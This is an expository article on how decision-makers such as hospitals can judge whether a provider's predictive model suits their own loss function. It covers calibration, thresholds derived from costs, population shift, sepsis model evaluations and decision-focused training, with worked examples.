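# Assuring decision-makers that a model trained for a different loss function will work in their own setting

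## What a decision-maker needs to know before relying on someone else's model

Hospitals, banks and public agencies often act on probabilities from a model that somebody else, the provider, trained. The provider fitted the model to its own data and judged it by its own measure of error. The decision-maker, who acts on the predictions and bears the resulting loss, has different patients or customers and a different loss function. Assurance is whatever the provider can truthfully promise about how the model will serve the decision-maker, together with a way to check that promise.

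*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that offers many clinics the same model for diagnosing skin disease. The model takes an image of a lesion and returns a probability for each of several conditions. The clinics have different treatments available and different costs, and a clinic's costs change when a new treatment arrives. The company trained the model without knowing any of this. Each clinic may reasonably worry that a model trained for a different loss function will lead to decisions that are bad under its own.

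Many hospitals rely on models built by someone else. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, based on survey answers from 2,203 hospitals. Of the hospitals using it, 74% had models from the company behind their health-record software and 68% had models from other outside developers. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted machine learning evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models in 2024. However, a model's accuracy is only loosely related to the losses a hospital will incur from its decisions.

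### Two promises

A predictor is a function that takes what is known about a case, such as an image, and returns a probability for each possible outcome. The decision-maker has a set of actions (treat, send home, order a biopsy) and a decision loss, which is a table of numbers for how bad each action is under each outcome. The decision-maker can calculate an action's expected loss by averaging its losses across the outcomes, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The action with the lowest expected loss is called the best response, and it is the right choice if the predicted probabilities are true.

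For a yes-or-no decision, the best response is to act when the predicted probability reaches a threshold. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and going without on a wet day incurs a loss of 0.9, so the best response is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. Someone deciding whether to hold a party outdoors can use the same forecast, but their loss is different and so is their threshold.

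Zhao and colleagues argue that a decision-maker wants two things from the provider, *no regret* and *accurate loss estimation*. No regret means that the average loss from following the best response is no higher than from any other rule in a stated set for turning the predictions into actions. Accurate loss estimation means that the average loss the decision-maker computes from the predictions equals the average loss it then incurs. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the same pair "no regrets" and "no surprises".

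In symbols, let p be the prediction, a(p) the best response to it, ℓ the decision loss and y the actual outcome. Let ỹ be an imaginary outcome drawn with the predicted probability p. Then the promises are:

- No regret: E[ℓ(a(p), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(δ(p), y)] for every rule δ in the set.
- Accurate loss estimation: E[ℓ(a(p), ỹ)] = E[ℓ(a(p), y)].

The promise is useful because the left side of the second line can be computed without knowing any outcomes. A hospital often learns what happened to its patients late, and for some it never does, so a loss it can compute in advance may be the only one it can use for planning.

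The rules δ in the first line take only the prediction as input. A dermatologist who also reads the patient's history is using a rule outside this set, and may well achieve a lower loss than the best response without breaking the promise. The provider also needs to state which losses are covered. It can offer decision calibration, which means that both promises hold for a declared collection of losses and rules. A clinic can then check whether its own loss is in the collection.

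### Two gaps

These promises can fail because the provider trained the model to minimise a different loss from the decision-maker's, or trained it on a different population. The loss gap and the population gap have different remedies, so it helps to treat them separately.

A predictor that gave the true probability of every outcome in every case would close the loss gap for all buyers at once. The expected loss computed from its predictions would be the real expected loss, whatever the table of costs, so choosing the action with the smallest expected loss would be the best anyone could do with that information. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows formally that an agent that cares about its average result needs only the true probabilities for each case. The provider's choice of training loss would also stop mattering. The usual choices,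 squared error and log loss, are *proper*, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability, so training that fully succeeded under either would produce the same predictor.

No real training run recovers the true probabilities. The data contain only outcomes, such as whether a lesion was a melanoma. The provider also searches within a limited family of functions, and training picks the member closest to the truth. Gopalan and Hu point out that the training loss defines what "closest" means. The remaining error tends to fall where the training loss penalizes it lightly, which may be where it does serious harm in a particular clinic.

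The provider also cannot tell how much of the model's error a better model could remove. Squared error is the sum of the model's distance from the true probabilities and the randomness of the outcomes themselves, and the provider can measure only the total. A high total might mean that the disease is hard for anyone to predict or that the model is too simple.

An accurate model's predictions can lead a decision-maker to underestimate their losses, even when the population has not changed. Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven diagnostic categories, and reached about 90% accuracy. They then considered a hospital that must decide whether to treat each lesion, with a high loss for leaving a malignant lesion untreated and a moderate loss for treating a benign one. Over repeated random splits of the dataset, the hospital's true loss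 was generally much greater than the loss it would have computed from the network's predictions. The training and test images came from the same collection, so a change of population cannot explain the difference.

The population gap is the difference between the source population, on which the provider trained and tested the model, and the target population, on which the decision-maker will use it. Statisticians distinguish three ways the two can differ.

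- *Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of inputs, while the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same. A clinic whose patients are older than the provider's is an example.
- *Label shift* is a change in how frequent the outcomes are, while each outcome goes on producing the same inputs. In an example from Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, a pandemic makes a viral pneumonia more common among patients having lung X-rays.
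- *Concept shift* is a change in how the outcome depends on the input. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* has the example of a hospital that intervenes earlier, so that fewer patients in the same physiological state go on to deteriorate.

A model that predicts perfectly in its original setting would stay perfect only under covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) notes that a predictor carries over directly in that case, though a model that was too simple to begin with may need correction, for instance by reweighting the original training cases. The effect of label shift is easy to underestimate. If infection becomes more common, an infected lung looks the same on an X-ray as before, but the same X-ray is now more likely to come from an infected patient, so the old probability is too low.

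Common performance figures can hide errors in a model's predicted probabilities. In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, a model still ranked patients fairly well on new data, but its probabilities were consistently too high or too low because dengue was more common or less common there than in the training data. A clinic that compares a probability with a threshold would have made the wrong decision for some of those patients.

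*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy a dermatology model lost on cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. On held-out cases from the sources it was trained on, the model included the reference diagnosis in its top three 83% of the time. At the new clinics, the rate was 74% for photographs taken by clinicians and 71% for those taken by patients. Resampling the clinic cases to match the mix of conditions in the development data raised accuracy to 84% and 79%, respectively. Age, sex and skin type had no significant association with the model's errors. Most of the drop therefore looks like label shift, or something close to it. Top-three accuracy is not a decision loss, so these figures do not measure how much the drop would have increased the loss at any particular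 clinic.

The population gap can also exist at the hospital that collected the data. Castro and colleagues observe that doctors refer a patient for biopsy only if the lesion already looks suspicious. A dataset with biopsy-confirmed labels is therefore unrepresentative of pigmented lesions in general, even those at the same hospital.

### One model, two hospitals

This example shows how the same error affects different buyers. A model sorts 1,000 patients into two groups. It assigns 600 of them a 5% risk of a disease, but 15% of them have it. It assigns the other 400 a 30% risk, and 30% of them have it. Two hospitals use the model on similar patients to decide whom to treat. Neither hospital counts any loss for treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one untreated.

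Hospital A assigns a loss of 9 to a missed case and 1 to a needless treatment. If a patient's risk is p, treating is its best response when 9p exceeds 1 − p, which is when p exceeds 0.1. So it treats the 400 and leaves the 600 untreated. Based on the predictions, it expects a loss of 600 × 0.05 × 9 = 270 from missed cases and 400 × 0.70 = 280 from needless treatments, for a total of 550. But 15% of the 600 are actually cases, so the loss from missed cases is 600 × 0.15 × 9 = 810 and the total is 1,090. Treating the 600 as well would have replaced that 810 with a loss of 600 × 0.85 = 510 and reduced the total by 300.

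Hospital B assigns a loss of 1 to each kind of error, so its threshold is 0.5 and it treats nobody. It expects 30 missed cases in the low group and 120 in the high group, a loss of 150. Its actual loss is 210, but no other rule would have reduced it. Most patients in both groups are healthy, so treating either group would have increased the loss.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed case | 9 | 1 |
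| Cost of a needless treatment | 1 | 1 |
| Treats when risk exceeds | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Loss expected from the predictions | 550 | 150 |
| Loss suffered | 1,090 | 210 |
| Lowest loss possible with these predictions | 790 | 210 |

The model fails Hospital A on both promises. It fails Hospital B only on accurate loss estimation, because the low group's true risk of 0.15 is on the same side of B's threshold as the predicted 0.05. The opposite can also happen when errors in two groups cancel in the total, so that the expected loss is estimated correctly even though a different rule would do better.

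The fault makes Hospital A's loss 38% higher than it needs to be, but it raises the provider's own measure, mean squared error, by less than 4%. The model's mean squared error on these patients is 0.1665, and it would be 0.1605 if the model gave the low group the correct figure of 0.15. A provider might not bother to investigate such a small difference.

Either gap could have produced the error. The provider may have fitted the model badly to its own patients, or it may have fitted it well and then sold it into a region where low-scoring patients are ill three times as often. The hospitals suffer the same loss in both cases, and neither hospital can tell from the predictions alone that anything is wrong, or which gap is responsible.

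### Averages over a population

If the provider corrects the low group's risk to 0.15, both promises hold for both hospitals. Hospital A now treats everybody and loses 790, Hospital B still treats nobody and loses 210, and each loss is what the hospital expected.

The model's probabilities hold on average. The figure of 0.15 describes 600 people together, and they could be 300 with no risk and 300 with a risk of 0.30. Hospital A would then be treating 300 people who had no chance of being ill, and a predictor that could tell the two groups apart would cut the hospital's loss from 790 to 490. This is consistent with the no-regret guarantee, which only compares decision rules that use the same predictions. Zhao and colleagues caution that the provider makes the guarantee to the clinic, which treats many patients, and that the clinic cannot pass it on to each of them. The same problem arises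 with small groups. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor whose probabilities are right across the whole population but wrong for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few for the error to show up in the overall figure.

The promises also give little assurance that a model is informative. Simeone notes that a predictor can report the overall frequency for every case and still have accurate probabilities in the average sense. Here, such a predictor would assign a risk of 0.21 to all 1,000 patients. Hospital A would treat everybody and lose 790, which is 300 less than it lost with the original model, even though the original model separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients.

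Even when both promises hold, a model does not help every buyer equally. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves this with a constructed example. The corrected model does not help Hospitals A and B, which would do just as well knowing only the overall rate of disease. A third hospital that counted a missed case as a loss of 4 would have a threshold of 0.2, which lies between the two groups' risks. It would treat the group of 400, leave the group of 600 untreated and lose 640, compared with 790 for treating everyone and 840 for treating no one.

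## Writing down the decision, the outcome and the population

The same model can work well for one hospital and badly for another because their losses differ. Before asking a provider for assurance, a decision-maker therefore has to write down its own losses, the outcome it wants predicted, and who will be scored and when. All later checks compare the model with this statement, so none of them can show that the statement names the wrong outcome or the wrong patients.

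### From costs to a threshold

The statement starts with the actions that a prediction could change. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, treats "predicts deterioration" as too vague a purpose. The tool should be linked to something a clinician would do differently, such as reassessing the patient, ordering more tests or transferring their care.

The next step is to put a cost on each action under each outcome. With two actions and two outcomes, only two differences matter. C_FP, the cost of a false positive, is how much worse it is to act than to hold back when the outcome does not occur. C_FN, the cost of a false negative, is how much worse it is to hold back than to act when the outcome does occur. If the outcome has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the best response when (1 − p) ×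 C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a hospital is deciding when a nurse should carry out a full sepsis assessment, and it considers a missed case 12 times as bad as an unnecessary assessment. Its risk threshold for an assessment is 1/(1 + 12), or about 7.7%.

Using differences makes it easier to handle treatments with side effects. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. They assume that the side effect is as harmful as a heart attack, so harm can be measured in heart attacks. For someone who would not have had a heart attack, giving the drug does 0.01 more harm on average than withholding it. For someone who would have had one, the drug prevents 0.10 and causes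 0.01, so withholding it does 0.09 more harm than giving it. The threshold is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10%. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A hospital that changes its treatment may therefore need a new threshold for the same model.

Clinicians may find it easier to state a threshold than to say how much worse one kind of error is than another. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which implies that the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

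The same calculation works for more than two actions. Suppose the hospital with the sepsis alert can also repeat the patient's observations in an hour, with a loss of 0.3 if the patient does not have sepsis and 4 if they do, because treatment starts late. The expected losses are 12p for doing nothing, 0.3 + 3.7p for repeating the observations and 1 − p for the full assessment. Repeating the observations is best when the probability of sepsis, p, is between about 3.6% and 14.9%, so the hospital now needs the model to be accurate near two thresholds.

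A threshold fixes only the ratio of the losses from the two kinds of error, so a decision-maker who wants to forecast total loss also needs their amounts. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* discusses an early-warning system in Wisconsin schools that predicts whether pupils will graduate on time. Officials use its predictions to sort pupils into high, medium and low risk. Several loss functions would produce the same three categories, and an estimate of the officials' loss based on the predictions might be correct under one and wrong under another.

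The formula also assumes that the decision-maker can decide each case separately. A hospital with a fixed number of intensive-care beds has to take the patients at highest risk, wherever the cutoff falls. For such decisions, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends ranking measures, such as the share of true cases among the K patients with the highest scores.

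### When the costs are known only as a range

Doctors and patients often disagree about costs. Decision curve analysis compares strategies across a range of thresholds, so that they may not have to settle the disagreement. At each threshold t, the analyst calculates the net benefit of a strategy:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of cases

The factor t/(1 − t) equals C_FP/C_FN, so the formula adds 1 for each true positive and subtracts this ratio for each false positive. At any one threshold, the strategy with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected decision loss.

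Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical group of men with raised levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Of every 1,000 men, 100 have high-grade cancer. A second test detects 40 of these cancers and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 men without high-grade cancer. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 men at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Needless biopsies that offset one cancer found | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy if the test is positive | Biopsy no one |
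|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 52.6 | 35.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −125 | 17.5 | 0 |

The test is the best of the three strategies for any threshold between about 7% and 31%. A clinic whose doctors have thresholds between 10% and 20% can therefore adopt it without agreeing on a single threshold. If some of its doctors have a threshold of 5%, the clinic does have to agree on one, because biopsying everyone is the better strategy at 5%.

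A decision curve plots these numbers for every threshold, with one line per strategy. The decision-maker should choose the range of thresholds before looking at the plot, or they may be tempted to pick one in which the model looks good. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but specifies in advance that only 5% to 30% will count. Choosing a threshold in that range means treating a missed malignancy as between 19 times (at 5%) and 2.33 times (at 30%) as bad as an unnecessary referral.

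A curve that the provider drew for its own patients may be wrong for the buyer's patients. If only 5% of the men had high-grade cancer and the test worked as before, then for every 1,000 men it would find 20 cancers and wrongly flag 95 men. At a threshold of 20%, the net benefit would be −3.75 per 1,000 men, so it would be better to biopsy no one than to use the test.

Two models' curves can cross within the range, so neither is better throughout. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss over the range, treating every relative cost in it as equally likely. This is easy to calculate by moving any prediction outside the range to the nearest end, computing the squared error, and subtracting what a perfect predictor would score after the same adjustment.

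### What different training losses deliver

A decision-maker can use its decision loss to score the predictions themselves. Let a(q) be the best response to a prediction q, and give the prediction the score S(q, y) = ℓ(a(q), y), which is the loss that results when the decision-maker trusts it. If the true probability is p, reporting any other q can only lead to the same action as a(p) or a worse one, so:

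E[S(p, y)] ≤ E[S(q, y)] for every q

The score is therefore a proper loss, like squared error and log loss. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) use this fact in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* to treat a provider with many customers as trying to minimise many proper losses with a single predictor.

A decision loss is a weak proper loss because many wrong predictions score as well as the truth. With a threshold of 7.7%, predictions of 10% and 90% lead to the same action and so get the same score. Squared error and log loss avoid this weakness because they average over all possible thresholds. If a false positive at threshold t has a loss of t and a false negative has a loss of 1 − t, squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, is proportional to the average decision loss with every threshold from 0 to 1 weighted equally. Log loss gives each threshold a weight of 1/(t(1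 − t)), which is about 101 at a threshold of 1% and 4 at 50%. A provider therefore has a reason to prefer log loss if it cares about buyers for whom one kind of error is far worse than the other, such as those screening for a rare and deadly disease.

A low average loss across thresholds does not guarantee a low loss at any one of them. Still, it is a better guide than accuracy, which measures loss only at the 50% threshold and so treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers, while fewer than 15% reported a Brier score or log loss.

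Other training losses produce scores that a buyer cannot read as probabilities, even if training succeeds completely.

- A *ranking loss* penalises the model when a negative case scores higher than a positive one. It depends only on comparisons between scores, so adding 0.2 to every score leaves it unchanged. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by 10 has no effect on the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of ranking. However, a man with a 40% risk of cancer would then hear that his risk was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy.
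- A *class-reweighted loss* counts errors on the rarer outcome more heavily. If the provider trains with log loss and gives positive cases a weight of w, the ideal score for a case with true probability p is wp/(wp + 1 − p). With a weight of 9, a patient with a 10% risk gets a score of 0.5. A buyer who knows the weight can undo the distortion by calculating s/(s + w(1 − s)) from the score s.
- *Hinge loss*, which providers use to train support vector machines, penalises any case that is not on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin. Its ideal score is +1 when the true probability is above 50% and −1 when it is below. Patients with risks of 1% and 40% would get the same score, which is useless to a hospital with a threshold of 7.7%.

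When the outcome is a quantity, a model trained with squared error learns to predict the average, but the decision may depend on something else. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a shop that has to order stock before it knows the demand. If each unit costs 1 to order and each unit of unmet demand costs 4, the shop should order the amount that demand has a 75% chance of staying below. The shop could not work out that amount from even a perfect forecast of average demand. A buyer with this kind of decision should ask the provider for a quantile or a full distribution.

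### The wrong outcome

A model can predict its target well and still mislead the decision-maker if that target is not the outcome that the decision-maker's loss depends on. For example, hospitals can compute a sepsis label from their records in several ways.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of the sepsis model sold by the health-record company Epic. In May 2025 Epic reported that 78 healthcare organisations were using this version. The researchers trained it to predict Sepsis-3, a definition common in clinical research, on about 250,000 encounters at their own hospital group, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. They then ran it on 198,494 later encounters without showing clinicians the scores. They compared the scores with Sepsis-3 and two other definitions: SEP-1, which the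 US government uses for reporting hospital quality, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which public-health agencies use for surveillance.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
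| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. The model's area was highest on SEP-1, although it had been trained on Sepsis-3. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises how many of the flagged patients have sepsis, and it was highest on Sepsis-3. Part of the difference arises because SEP-1 sepsis is rarer, and random scores would achieve an area equal to the share of encounters with sepsis. The model's area was about 8 times this baseline on Sepsis-3, 13 times on SEP-1 and 5.5 times on the Adult Sepsis Event.

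The last two rows use a cutoff that balances missed cases against false alarms. For the hospital with a threshold of 7.7%, they lead to opposite conclusions. Responding to an alert is better than ignoring it only if the share of flagged patients who have sepsis is above the hospital's threshold. The share is above it if the hospital's losses come from Sepsis-3 cases, but not under either of the other definitions. The decision curves also showed more net benefit for Sepsis-3 and SEP-1 than for the Adult Sepsis Event. Under all three definitions, the model was useful only at low thresholds.

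The scores run from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. At every cutoff they set, no more than half of the flagged encounters had sepsis. The calibration error of 0.05 means that predicted and observed risks differed by about 5 percentage points on average, which is large for a population where only 2.9% had sepsis.

The study also shows why the statement has to specify who will be scored and when. About 68% of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended without admission. Few of those patients had sepsis, and they are relatively easy to tell apart from seriously ill patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the area under the ROC curve for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall, and the best-balanced cutoff was a score of 18 instead of 9. A hospital that plans to use the alert only for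 admitted patients should therefore disregard the overall figure.

Timing matters because an alert is of little use once clinicians suspect sepsis. When the researchers kept only the scores from before the first order for a lactic acid test, which often signals such suspicion, the area under the ROC curve for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75. It did not fall when they kept only the scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. The unit of analysis matters too. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes, and when the researchers assessed each score separately by whether sepsis followed within 24 hours, the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.05. A useful statement might therefore read "adults admitted from the emergency department, scored every 15 minutes until a clinician orders a lactic acid test, with the Adult Sepsis Event as the outcome".

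*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a classic case of predicting the wrong outcome because a proxy looked reasonable. US health systems used a commercial model to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health care system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

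The model's cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so checking them against actual costs would not have revealed the problem, and retraining on local cost data would have reproduced it. The only remedy was to predict something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions.

### Retraining for one decision or using a general predictor

Once the statement is complete, the decision-maker can either ask for a model trained on its own decision loss or apply its own threshold to a general predictor. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest way to retrain is *cost-sensitive training*, where the provider weights each false positive by C_FP and each false negative by C_FN. *Decision-focused learning* extends the idea to more complicated decisions, such as choosing a delivery route when travel times are uncertain.

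Liu gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a measurement x of conditions such as the weather. The least-squares line fits the cost data well but puts the switch between routes at about x = 4, when it should be at about x = 1. A line with a much worse fit puts the switch in the right place and leads to better decisions. The least-squares line is determined mostly by costs at high values of x, where the choice of route is already obvious.

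Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training on the error in the decision instead. Let c be the true costs, ĉ the predicted costs, and w(ĉ) the route that would be cheapest if the predictions were correct. Their SPO loss is the true cost of the chosen route minus the true cost of the best one:

SPO(ĉ, c) = c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c)

This loss is hard to minimise because training normally follows the slope of the loss, and this one is flat almost everywhere. A small change to the model usually leaves the chosen route the same, and the loss jumps at the points where the route changes. Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced it with a convex approximation called SPO+. Suppose the uncertain route turns out to cost 0.4 more than the other. The SPO loss is 0 if the model predicted that it would cost more, even slightly, and 0.4 if the model predicted that it would cost less.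 The SPO+ loss is 0 only if the predicted difference was at least 0.2, and it rises steadily as the prediction falls below that. With two actions, SPO+ is a form of hinge loss.

In experiments on choosing routes and investment portfolios, training with the SPO+ loss improved decisions most when the model was *misspecified*, meaning that no member of the model family matched the true relationship, as when fitting a straight line to a curve. Decision-focused training shifts such a model's errors to cases where they do little harm to the decision.

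Predicting first can be better when the model family contains the truth. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) measured regret, the extra loss compared with the best possible decisions. In a simple simulation with two actions, the regret from predicting first fell roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of training cases n grew, while the regret from training directly on decisions fell only as n^(−2/3). Cutting regret tenfold would take 10 times as much data when predicting first and about 32 times as much when training directly on decisions. Hu and colleagues explain that least squares uses the size of every error, whereas direct training cannot distinguish two models that make the same decisions on the training cases.

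They also compared the methods on a simulated road grid with 40 segments. With a correct model, predicting first did better. With an overly simple linear model, SPO+ did better, although its decisions could still be poor. With a flexible model able to approximate the truth closely, predicting first did almost as well as it had with the correct model, and SPO+ did worse. This last comparison is probably the most relevant to a modern provider, which is seldom limited to linear models. It also suggests that a buyer whose general model performs badly should try a more flexible one before paying for decision-focused training.

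Later work found a similar pattern for other cost functions. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that, for a broad class of nonlinear cost functions, predicting first works better than training on decisions when the model family contains the truth and there is enough data. Real models are always at least slightly wrong. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) finds that training on decisions makes large regrets less likely when the model is wrong enough, but predicting first can still make very large regrets less likely when the model is nearly right.

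When the model is badly wrong relative to the noise in the data, it may be best not to use it. In that case, according to *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025), choosing the decision that would have performed best on past data beats decision-focused training, which beats training the model to predict and then choosing a decision from its predictions. Liu's 2026 tutorial likewise recommends decision-focused training mainly for misspecified models. Most of this evidence comes from theory and simulations of problems such as routing and stock control, so it is only a rough guide to a hospital's yes-or-no decisions.

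Retraining also has practical drawbacks. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) identifies repeatedly solving the decision problem during training as the main bottleneck. *DFF* (2025) warns that training from scratch on a decision loss may fail to converge, and that the predictions can lose their physical meaning, so a predicted travel time may no longer resemble an actual one. Hu and colleagues consider meaningful predictions crucial for decision support, because people can examine them and work out what would happen under different constraints.

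These burdens grow with the number of buyers. A provider with 50 clinics that each revise their costs twice a year would have to train and validate 100 models a year, and each clinic would have to disclose its costs. With a general predictor, a clinic whose costs change only has to recalculate its threshold.

A retrained model may also be unsuitable for people making other decisions. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer, for use in deciding who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Experts disagree about whether the risk threshold for taking it should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers trained one model in the ordinary way and modified another to focus on a threshold of 2%. Averaged over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the modified model had the lower log loss, 0.0123 compared with 0.0153. Over all thresholds it was clearly worse, at 0.193 compared with 0.155.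 The modified model would therefore be better for a clinic considering tamoxifen, even if its doctors could not agree on a threshold within that range, but the ordinary model would be better for a clinic using the same risk estimates to decide on a much more harmful treatment, with a far higher threshold.

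## Calibrating predictions for a set of decisions

A general predictor can serve 50 clinics with 50 different thresholds if it is *calibrated*, which means that among the cases given a probability of q, the outcome occurs with frequency q. A provider can often make a trained model much better calibrated by adjusting its predictions, without retraining it or knowing the clinics' loss functions.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

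For a yes-or-no outcome, calibrated predictions give every decision-maker accurate loss estimation and no regret, whatever their table of losses. Among the cases with a prediction of q, a fraction q have the outcome, so the average loss from any action on these cases equals the loss a decision-maker would calculate from q. The best response has the lowest calculated loss, so it also has the lowest actual loss. Any other rule that uses only the prediction has to choose from the same actions for this same group, so it can't do better. Averaging over all values of q extends both results to the full set of cases.

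Calibration does not determine one correct probability for each case. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can give the same day different chances of rain, one 60% and the other 30%, because each groups that day with different days.

Predictors are never perfectly calibrated in practice, but small calibration errors can do only limited harm. Gopalan and colleagues restate a bound for decisions in which, for any one action, the outcome can change the loss by at most 1. Adjusting the predictions before acting on them can then reduce the average loss per case by at most twice the average calibration error. In the two-hospital example, the model is wrong by 10 percentage points for 60% of patients, so its average error is 0.06. For Hospital A, the outcome can change the loss by 9, so the bound is 2 × 0.06 × 9 = 1.08 per patient. The hospital's actual regret was 0.3 per patient.

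To recalibrate a model, the provider takes some cases that it did not use for training. It compares the model's predictions for these cases with the outcomes, and fits a function that converts each old prediction into a new one. The most common methods differ in how flexible this function is.

- *Temperature scaling* converts the prediction p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and divides them by a single number T. A T above 1 pulls every prediction towards 50%, which corrects an overconfident model. No prediction crosses 50%, so accuracy stays the same.
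- *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also shift all the predictions up or down.
- *Isotonic regression* fits a step function of any shape, as long as it never decreases.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes Platt scaling as particularly effective for support vector machines and boosted trees, whose predictions tend to have an S-shaped distortion. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the predictions, but it overfits more easily.

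Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it cannot fully correct the hospitals' model, which correctly predicts a 30% risk for 400 patients but predicts 5% instead of 15% for the other 600. The temperature that minimises log loss is about 1.6, which changes the 5% prediction to about 14% and the 30% prediction to about 37%. Hospital A would now treat everyone, which is the right decision, but it would expect a loss of 770 and incur 790. Hospital B would expect a loss of 230 and incur 210. Platt scaling fits two numbers, so with only two groups it can match both risks exactly.

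Temperature scaling also can't undo the effect of a class-reweighted training loss. In the earlier example, a weight of 9 turned a 10% risk into a score of 50%. The log-odds of 50% are zero, and stay zero when divided by any temperature. Platt scaling can correct the score by subtracting ln 9 from the log-odds. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found a failure of this kind on a standard dataset for predicting which telephone customers will leave. The predictions of models built from many decision trees and trained with class weights clustered around two peaks, and temperature scaling did not correct them. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five models tested.

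### One isotonic fit for every loss

The usual way to compute an isotonic regression is the *pool adjacent violators* algorithm. It sorts the cases by prediction and starts with each case in its own pool. Whenever a pool's average outcome is at least as high as that of the next pool up, it merges the two. Suppose six patients, from lowest to highest prediction, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second patient's outcome is higher than the third's, so the algorithm merges them into a pool with an average of 1/2. That is still higher than the fourth patient's 0, so the fourth joins the pool and the average falls to 1/3. Each patient's new prediction is the average of their pool, which gives 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

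The algorithm was designed to minimise squared error, but Gopalan and colleagues prove that, among all non-decreasing adjustments, its fit also minimises every other proper loss on the calibration data. Their proof uses the fact that moving a prediction closer to the truth never increases a proper loss. Suppose 50% of a lower-scored pool are ill and 30% of the next pool up. A non-decreasing function might predict 35% and 45% for them. Raising the 35% to 45% brings the lower pool's prediction closer to its true rate and leaves the other pool's unchanged, so it cannot increase any proper loss. A move like this is always available when two pools are out of order, so merging them is safe for every buyer.

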